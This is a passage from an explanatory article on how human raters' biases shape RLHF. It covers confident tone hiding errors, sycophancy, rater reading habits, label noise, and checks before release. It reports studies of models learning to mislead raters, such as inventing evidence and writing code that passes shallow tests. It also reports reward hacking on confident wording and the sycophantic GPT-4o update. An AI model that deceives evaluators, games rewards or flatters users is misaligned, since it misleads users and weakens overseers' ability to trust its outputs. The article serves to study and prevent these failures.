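The error-checkers also gave an overall score, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than those of raters who hadn't checked for errors. Hosking and colleagues call this a priming effect and regard the error-checkers' scores as biased. But developers who want preferences to reflect the facts could use the effect by having raters check the facts before they choose. Some of the difference may arise because raters want their own answers to be consistent.

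### When one impression affects every criterion

To test raters' attention, the researchers sometimes replaced one of the two texts with the same model's answer to a different prompt. For example, a rater might see a request for a product description next to a summary of a news article. The replacement is irrelevant to the request, but its facts are no less likely to be true.

Raters scored the misplaced answer below the other one more than 97% of the time, so almost all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it down for relevance, and their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting did not get worse. But they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt.

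Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer and let it influence how they judge each criterion, which psychologists call a halo effect. This may also be why the correctness and helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2 were so closely related. Alternatively, some raters may have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", despite instructions to the contrary. Worked examples could correct that misunderstanding, but might do less to reduce the influence of first impressions.

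### Errors in assertive answers

In a second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer in a particular style, such as cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Raters again marked errors, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each error type. The table excludes refusals because the cautious instruction had raised their rate from 3.5% to 24%.

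| Instruction to the model | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, raters | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

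If the researchers' rates hold for all the answers, the raters caught at most 57% of the cautious answers that contained factual errors, 21% of those written without a style instruction, and 9% of the assertive ones. The real shares are lower if any of the raters' marks were false alarms.

These shares are rough because the 300 checks were spread over five styles, with about 60 for each. The published percentages are consistent with 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance, so we can't be sure that the assertive answers contained more errors. But nothing suggests that they were more accurate, and raters reported less than a third as many factual errors in them as in the cautious answers.

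The instructions changed more than the tone. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which left fewer places for raters to miss an error. The researchers were testing their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their checks were "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". The models are long obsolete, and current ones may make subtler errors that are easier or harder to disguise with a confident tone. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4o, in English and other languages, and reached the conclusion stated in its title.

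Hosking and colleagues also found that one group's ratings of the answers' assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with another group's quality scores. For complexity of language, the correlation was 0.53. These correlations don't show that a confident tone makes an answer seem better, because models may also write more confidently when they have a good answer. The deliberate changes of style are better evidence of cause. Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, and assertive ones scored slightly higher than those without a style instruction. The cautious answers may have deserved their low scores, though, if they were also less informative.

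### Evidence that correctness does count

A later study seems to contradict the regression. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) found that correctness was among the attributes that best predict preference. They used public data on human choices between AI answers, covering 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from Chatbot Arena and 80 reasoning questions from MT-Bench.

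Three AI judges scored each explanation on 12 attributes, and the researchers scored a random sample themselves. They then trained a model to predict people's choices from the scores and used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction among the attributes that contributed to it. Repeating this for each of the two collections and four sources of scores produced eight lists of the five most influential attributes. Correctness is on all eight lists and comes first on three.

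| | Hosking and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Summaries, product descriptions, how-to guides | Mathematics, logic and general reasoning |
| Who expressed a preference | Paid raters | Mostly users of a public website |
| Who judged correctness | Other paid raters | AI models, and the researchers for a sample |
| What the result measures | The fall in score when an error is present | The attribute's contribution to predicted choices |

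The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Someone who asks a mathematical question can often see that one answer is wrong, especially if two answers disagree, but a false detail in a product description is harder to notice. The raters may matter too, since people who ask their own questions probably know and care more about the answers, but neither study tested this.

The measures also differ. Hosking and colleagues relied on raters to identify the errors, and their second experiment suggests that raters missed most of the factual ones. A regression on such marks will underestimate how much real errors matter. Rarity alone can't explain the low weight of factual errors, because refusals were rarer and had the largest weight. SHAP, by contrast, gives more importance to attributes that often differ between answers, as correctness does in mathematics. An AI judge may also give a higher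 correctness score to an answer that seems good overall, which would make correctness look more influential than it is. The researchers' own scores reduce this worry, but they come from three people who did not report how well they agreed.

The findings are compatible if people reward correctness when they can recognise it. Plausibility, the second main predictor in Li and colleagues' study, supports this reading. They define it as whether an explanation seems believable "regardless of truth", and it came first or second on four of the eight lists. Self-consistency, the attribute closest to logic, appears on only one list. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same answers and have experts judge correctness without knowing which answers the raters preferred.

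### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Raters may encourage it by preferring answers that match what the user already believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 assistant data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then used these features to predict which answer the raters chose.

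Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred, though no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, and the two qualities conflict only when the user is wrong.

Sharma and colleagues tested this more directly by collecting 266 misconceptions and pairing a persuasive answer endorsing each one with an answer explaining why it was false. Five raters judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The raters did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so a wish to be agreed with can't explain their mistakes. The experiment mainly shows that a well-written falsehood can persuade people who have no sources to check.

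In a newer test, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated justified agreement from sycophancy. An AI grader judged whether the user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more supportive one, minus how often it was the less supportive one, in percentage points:

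| User's claim | Anthropic's 2022 data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested factual claim | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, since an answer should support a valid claim. The last row is more worrying for Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment, which recruited people in five countries to study diverse values, shows a slight preference in the other direction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rater's role matters, but the collections also differ in their prompts and answers. They do not report false factual claims separately in their main results, though that category would be the most useful for judging how raters treat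 facts.

Flattery alone may have little effect on independent raters. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose the excessively agreeable version about half the time, while AI judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. The result comes from 100 pairs, and the prompts expressed opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, not false beliefs about facts.

People who talk to a model themselves may react differently. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and had 200 people discuss policy questions with one version each. In a separate test, a simulated user pressed the model to accept false answers. The version told to put accuracy above agreement ended that test with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions. Yet participants trusted the more accurate version less and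 rated their satisfaction with it at 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the model without special instructions.

This doesn't show that people prefer false answers. Naveed and Fain note that the policy questions had no correct answer, and that the accurate version may have seemed cold as well as less agreeable. Raters also did not rate the two deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the model without instructions, so more agreement doesn't always lead to higher ratings.

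Participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) talked to three AI systems and chose one to continue with. They picked the sycophantic one in 54.6% of 500 choices. People who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. Developers who train on users' ratings should therefore ask separately whether the answer was correct, and check a sample of the replies.

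A cleaner test of sycophancy as a rater bias would keep both answers the same and change only the prompt. In one version the user asks a neutral question, and in the other the user first states the false belief. The facts are the same in both, so unbiased raters should not choose the false answer more often in the second version.

### What raters read before choosing

Raters can't notice an error in a sentence they haven't read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data, with three people judging each pair. The text was blurred except around the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed roughly what each person read and for how long.

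Raters often decided before reaching the end. Skipped words clustered near the ends of answers, and raters skipped more of them in the answer they rejected (21.7 on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). They may have recognised the worse answer early and stopped reading, but they may also have missed something good in the part they skipped. The study had no gold labels to check this.

In 54% of the judgements, raters returned to a section they had left, most often the answer they eventually chose. Raters who reread agreed with each other more, while those who went back and forth between the two answers agreed less. But pairs of raters who agreed had read almost the same share of the words (58%) as pairs who disagreed (57%). Two raters who both skip a false final sentence can agree perfectly, so de Langis and colleagues sensibly suggest comprehension questions about the later parts of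 answers.

Reading through a moving gap in blurred text is slower than normal reading, and people may skip more or less when they read normally. The answers were also short, at most 338 words, and raters may well skip a greater share of a long report.

### A short audit

Developers can test for the main biases with a few hundred items hidden among raters' ordinary work. They start with correct answers and make a copy of each with one deliberate error. They then prepare different versions of both and assign them to raters at random, ensuring that no rater sees two versions of the same item.

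| Check | What to change | What to count | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped order | Show each pair equally often in both orders | Wins for the answer on the left | Below 45% or above 55% in 400 comparisons |
| Matched length | Make the wrong answer as long as the correct one, then longer with true but useless sentences | Wins for the wrong answer | More wins when it is longer |
| Neutral tone | Write the same error in a neutral and a confident tone | Raters who miss the error | At least 10 points more in the confident version |
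| Planted errors | Put the same error near the start or the end | Raters who accept the answer | Most accept it, or many more do when the error is at the end |

The limits for the swapped-order check are based on chance variation. If raters have no position bias, the left answer should win half the time, and its share of wins will fall between about 45% and 55% in 95% of samples of 400. De Langis and colleagues found no bias towards either side, but another interface may produce one. The length check is worthwhile because attorneys' choices changed greatly when researchers reversed the difference in length.

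The 10-point limit for tone is a matter of judgement, and small samples can't reliably show whether a difference exceeds it. If 40% of 200 raters miss an error in a neutral tone and 55% of another 200 miss it in a confident one, the difference is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval is about 5 to 25, which includes the limit. Raters should also see correct answers in both tones. Otherwise, a group that marks errors everywhere would appear to be good at finding them.

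The same items can reveal a halo effect. Developers can add spelling mistakes to correct answers and count how many raters then report a factual error. If the number rises, spelling is affecting the scores for factual accuracy, which are meant to be separate.

The most serious result is a reversal, where most raters choose the correct answer when the two versions are similar in style but the wrong one when it is longer or more confident. Developers who find this should check how often the wrong answers in their real data are longer or more confident than the correct ones. If this is common, raters with sources should judge the affected comparisons again, checking the facts before they choose, because a model trained on the original judgements could learn to exploit the bias.

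## Training on imperfect judgements and checking the result

An audit catches some of the raters' mistakes, but developers always train on some wrong labels. How much harm this does depends on whether the errors are random or mostly favour the same kind of answer.

### Random errors and shared errors in training

Suppose that careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, and that 20% of the labels then flip at random because raters misclick or lose concentration. The share of labels that favour A is

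0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

In a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, the flips would reduce the gap between the two scores by about half, from ln(0.90 / 0.10), or 2.20, to ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05. A would still have the higher score.

The last column of the table shows the effect on the language model. It assumes the penalised reward from the standard procedure, with β set to 0.5, and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer. The model that maximises this reward gives A with odds of e^(gap/β) to 1.

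| Labels flipped | Labels for A | Score gap | Share of A after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | 98.8% |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 89.0% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

A stays ahead until half the labels are flipped. Developers can make up for random errors by collecting more data, though this is expensive. With 20% of labels flipped, they need about six times as many labels to estimate the true preference equally precisely. They could also lower β to about 0.24, which would bring A back to 98.8% but would amplify every other error in the reward.

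Random errors also make serious faults look more like slight ones. If careful raters would choose A 99% of the time, the gap without flipped labels is 4.60, more than twice the gap when they would choose A 90% of the time. With 20% of labels flipped, the gaps shrink to 1.35 and 1.05.

Shared errors are harder to fix. Suppose that raters tend to prefer confident wording, and the reward model has learned to give 1 point for a correct answer and 0.8 points for a confident tone. A model that is right half the time and sounds confident in 20% of its answers has an average score of

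0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.66

If the model learns to sound confident every time, its average score rises to 1.30, although it is still right only half the time. Being right every time would raise its score to only 1.16 if its tone stayed the same. More labels from the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.8 points they add for a confident tone.

### When approval rises and correctness does not

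In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used two now-obsolete 7-billion-parameter models and had people judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

In the first task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. The raters, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had the passage and three minutes per question. In the second task, the model wrote Python programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The gold labels for the questions came from readers without a time limit, and those for the programs came from unit tests, an average of 34 per problem.

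For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of answers and arguments in this task and one trained on general preferences collected by Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest unit tests. This reasonably imitated raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The reward's correlation with raters' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters. Still, that reward used no human preferences, and the programming result shows only how a model can exploit a shallow check.

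| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, raters ended up less accurate than random guessing.

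To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each case had about 100 such items, so each rate has a margin of error of about 10 points. The increases are too large to dismiss as chance, but their exact size is uncertain.

Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 for the earlier ones). The share of individual raters who got worse ranged from 71% in the first row to 90% in the last.

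The outputs suggest some reasons. Before training, the model sometimes began arguing for one answer and ended up defending the other, which raters noticed. After training, it argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, such as economic statistics that were not in the passage. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so raters relied more on their own tests. One faulty program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

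The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activations. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but was not much better than guessing on this one.

### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later raised a serious objection to the question-answering result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that neither reward model was given the passage during training, only the question, the two options and the argument. Without the passage, a reward model can score an argument on whether it sounds good, but not on whether it fits the text.

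The language model saw only the start of each passage, about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected these faults for the general reward model. They also switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering.

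| | Original set-up | Corrected set-up |
|---|---|---|
| What the language model read | The start of the passage | The whole passage |
| What the reward model read | No passage | The whole passage |
| Accuracy before training | About 52% | 49% |
| Accuracy after training | About 50% | 72% |

In a third run, they kept the newer model but again cut the passages short for the language model and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage probably caused most of the improvement. Unlike in the original set-up, however, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, so the original decline may also have depended on the older model.

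According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended leaving out the text as a deliberate choice, because real raters often can't check a long source either. That is true of some rating work, but the original paper doesn't mention the omission and presents the training as standard procedure. The experiment is better evidence about rewards that nobody can check against the source than about RLHF in general.

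The correction also leaves questions open. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they don't know how convincing the remaining 28% of wrong answers were. This matters because a model can become more accurate and also harder to catch when it is wrong. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the set-up cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. This may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read, though they doubt it explains most of the programming result.

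They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and question only how strongly the original experiment shows this. The lesson for developers is to print a few complete inputs before training and check that both the language model and the reward model receive what a rater would need to judge the answer. Doing so would probably have revealed the problem in this case.

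### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In one commercial case, the feedback came from ordinary users instead of hired raters. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon found it too flattering and agreeable, and on 28 April the company began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

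OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the model can either correct it or agree. The main reward is 0.6 points higher for correcting it, but the reward based on user ratings is 0.9 points higher for agreeing.

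| Weight of user ratings | Advantage of the correction |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.15 |
| 50% | 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9 = −0.15 |

Together, the two signals reward the model for correcting the user when the ratings have a weight below 40%, and for agreeing with the user when the weight is above 40%. Testing either signal alone would not reveal this change.

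The checks before release failed partly because they relied on the same kind of approval. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when user metrics look good.

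This is the company's own early assessment, and it gives no weights or results from training without the user ratings, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy those ratings caused. It also doesn't report whether the model gave more false answers, though a model that validates users' doubts and impulses is unlikely to correct their mistakes reliably.

### What users' corrections add

Users also give more informative feedback when they write that something in an answer is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests whether such comments help a model repair its answers.

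First, they had an AI model plant one error in each of 2,000 answers to difficult prompts, for instance by swapping cause and effect or leaving out an essential condition. The same model wrote a comment that a user might make about each error. They then took 1,000 real comments from public collections of conversations, excluding those that only expressed a personal wish, such as a request to make a recipe vegan. Two models revised the answers with and without the comments, and an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had dealt with the problem.

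| Answers and revising model | Fixed without the comment | Fixed with the comment | Judge's preference for the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The last column covers only the cases in which the revision with the comment solved the problem and the other did not. The judge compared the two revisions and should always have chosen the one with the comment. For Gemini 3 Flash on real conversations, it did so only about a third of the time.

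The judge could detect the planted errors in a simpler comparison. When two answers differed only in that one had cause and effect reversed, it preferred the original 96.6% of the time. After revision, the answers also differed in style and structure, and the judge often seemed to give these differences more weight than the remaining error. Developers who use an AI judge to choose which user comments to train on could therefore discard some of the most useful ones.

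Even vague comments helped the models repair the planted errors. Comments that identified the problem without saying how to fix it raised the share repaired by about 6 to 17 percentage points over no feedback, and comments that said only that the answer was wrong raised it by about 3 to 10 points. A thumbs-down given because of an error conveys about as much as the second kind of comment, though users also click it for other reasons.

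Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions but did not train a model on the comments, so it is only a reasonable guess that the benefit would carry over to training. The repair rates for real conversations are also uncertain, because they depend on an AI judge whose verdicts agreed poorly with a person's (a kappa of 0.24, against 0.81 for planted errors).

The results are consistent with what happened to GPT-4o, because a thumbs-up mostly records satisfaction, whereas a comment such as "you reversed cause and effect" contains a claim that someone can check. Users can also be mistaken, and a model trained to accept every correction would learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. Developers can have a rater confirm the error that a comment reports, then pair the original answer with a corrected one.

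### Giving reliable raters more weight

If much of the error is random, developers can reduce it by giving less weight to unreliable raters and disputed comparisons. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, built such a method on the Dawid-Skene procedure, which estimates raters' reliability from the ratings themselves. It has three parts:

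1. Estimate each rater's reliability and the most probable verdict on every comparison (A, B or a tie).
2. Drop the probable ties.
3. Multiply the training loss for each remaining pair by a weight that depends on how strongly reliable raters agree.

The weight starts from the share of reliability-weighted votes for each answer, P and 1 − P, with tie votes left out:

s = 1 + P · log₂ P + (1 − P) · log₂(1 − P)

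weight = ½ · (tanh(s / λ) + 1)

Here s is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the votes are evenly split, and λ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. With five equally reliable raters and λ set to 1, the weights are:

| Votes | s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The adjustment is mild. The formula never gives a weight below 0.5, so an evenly divided comparison still counts more than half as much as a unanimous one.

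Huang and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets with several ratings per comparison, using two language models and three training algorithms. They measured how often the trained models beat a reference model on automatic benchmarks. Of 36 results, 32 improved, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. When Llama-3-8B was trained with DPO on the dataset with named raters, the method raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gains came where ordinary training had produced very poor results. In one case the win rate rose from 6.1% to 26.1%, which was still below the 36.9% the same model had scored before any of this training.

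Most of the benefit seems to have come from the new verdicts rather than the weights. Removing the weights lowered the result from 46.6% to 45.4%, and removing the reliability estimates lowered it to 42.5%. The new verdicts also removed much more data, because they raised the share of comparisons classed as ties from about 12% to 29%. Dropping the comparisons about which raters felt least confident gave 45.2%, so a developer could get about half of the gain with a much simpler filter.

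These benchmarks measure which answer a judge prefers, and the training labels concerned helpfulness, so the results are not evidence of better facts or logic. The raters in the second dataset, HelpSteer2, are not publicly identified, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first rating on an item as one rater, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. Those estimates can't show which people were reliable.

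The method, like the Dawid-Skene procedure itself, does little about errors that raters share. If all five raters choose a false answer because it sounds confident, that comparison gets the highest weight, so developers still need gold labels.

### Training reward models on raters' reasons

Two raters can choose the same answer for different reasons, and a reward model can reach the right verdict by a shortcut. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a project at Alibaba, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such shortcuts. They trained generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict, on the raters' written reasons as well as their choices.

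One of their examples is a request for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The human rater preferred answer B because A exceeded the limit and left out the game's name. OpenAI's o3-mini also chose B, but it did not check the length and relied partly on B's heading, "Under 100 Characters". The larger model, o3, identified both of A's faults. If developers record only the choice, they will score both models as correct.

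The training data came from HelpSteer3, whose raters had explained their preferences in writing. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate points and discarded vague ones. During training, the reward model lists its own reasons in order of importance, and another model matches them to the raters' points, using each point at most once. The score for the reasons is higher when the matches come early in the list.

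Suppose that a rater made four points and the reward model gives five reasons, of which the first and third match. At the first match, one of one reasons is right, and at the third, two of three are:

score for reasons = (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the fourth and fifth reasons had matched instead, the score would be (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. The final reward is this score if the verdict agrees with the rater's choice, and 0 if not. The reward needs to depend on both the reasons and the verdict. When the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

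| Reward model and training | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Human points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts only | 83.6% | 70.0% | Not given |
| Qwen3-14B, verdicts and reasons | 86.7% | 79.1% | Not given |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdicts only | 84.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, verdicts and reasons | 87.1% | 82.0% | 37% |

The JudgeBench gains matter most for logic and fact, since that test has verifiable answers. The last column gives the average share of raters' points that the reward model found. Before training this share was 25%, so training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%, but fell to almost zero when the reasons also counted in training.

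Wang and colleagues then used each version of the larger reward model to train a language model. The language model was clearly better at creative writing with the version trained on reasons, scoring 69.1% compared with 62.0% with the other. On difficult general prompts the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. These tests don't establish that the better reward model made the language model more truthful.

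The method also can't correct errors that raters miss. If a rater chooses a confident false answer and cites its "clear explanation", training rewards the reward model for repeating that reason. Developers can look for such cases in the written reasons, so it makes sense to have someone check a sample of them against the facts before training.

### Combining preferences with a program's check

When a program can check the answer, developers can make correctness a condition for any reward and use human preferences to choose among correct answers:

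reward = c × (1 + p)

Here c is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails, and p is a preference score between 0 and 1. A wrong answer gets 0, however much raters like it. A plain correct answer with p = 0.2 gets 1.2, and a clearer one with p = 0.8 gets 1.8. Adding the scores is riskier because, with c + 2p, a wrong answer with p = 0.9 would get 1.8 and the plain correct one only 1.4.

Wen and colleagues did not test such a combination, but one of their follow-up experiments suggests why both parts are useful. They rewarded their models only for correct answers to the questions and for programs that passed every unit test. Correctness improved in both tasks, and the false positive rate rose much less than before. For programs, raters' confidence also became a better guide to whether the code worked. For questions, however, the explanations were generally unconvincing and often left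 raters unsure, because the reward did not encourage good explanations.

The same project shows that replacing raters with a program doesn't solve the problem if the program's check is as shallow as theirs. In the main programming experiment, a program also computed the reward, but it used only two simple tests, and the model learned to write code that fooled raters.

A strict condition can also leave a model with nothing to learn from, because all its answers get 0 if it fails every attempt at a difficult problem. Developers can include easier problems or give partial credit for verified steps. They still depend on raters with access to sources for claims that no program can check.

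### The test to run after training

A higher reward doesn't show that the model has improved, and neither does higher approval. Developers can find out by comparing the model before and after training on a set of questions with gold labels:

1. Set aside questions that played no part in training, with gold labels that don't come from the same quick ratings.
2. Have both versions of the model answer every question.
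3. Give the answers to raters in random order, without saying which version wrote them. No rater should see the same question twice.
4. Have the raters accept or reject each answer under the conditions in which they normally work.
5. Compare their approval, the gold correctness and the false positive rate for the two versions.

The table shows an invented example with 100 answers from each version. One kind of training only made the answers more confident, and another taught the model to avoid its obvious mistakes.

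| | Before training | After, more confident | After, fewer obvious mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| Correct answers that raters accept | 40 | 45 | 56 |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Approval | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 60% | 50% |

The more confident model has the highest approval rate of the three, but it is no more accurate than before, and raters now approve twice as many of its wrong answers.

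The false positive rate can also be misleading on its own. In the last column it rises from 30% to 50%, although raters accept as many wrong answers as before. It rises because the obvious mistakes have gone, so a larger share of the remaining ones are hard to spot. Developers should also report accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers, which is 15%, 30% and 15% here. Calculating the false positive rate only on questions that both versions get wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, helps to show whether a rise comes from more convincing wrong answers or from the loss of obvious mistakes.

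For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 40%, developers need about 350 wrong answers from each version of the model. For a rise from 30% to 50%, they need about 90. If the model is right 90% of the time, getting 350 wrong answers takes about 3,500 questions, so developers can use fewer questions by choosing ones that the model often gets wrong. The model will be right less often on these questions than in ordinary use, but the comparison between versions is still fair if developers choose the questions without favouring either version.

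It also helps to give a second group sources and unlimited time to judge a sample of the same answers. If they reject the wrong answers that the first group accepted, giving raters sources and more time could correct many of the labels. If they accept them too, these raters can't detect the errors even under those conditions.

Developers should decide before the test what result would stop a release. OpenAI's testers gave warnings before the GPT-4o update, but the company had no agreed rule for what to do when such warnings conflicted with good user ratings. One simple rule is to hold back any version that leads people to accept more wrong answers than the version it replaces, even if users prefer it.
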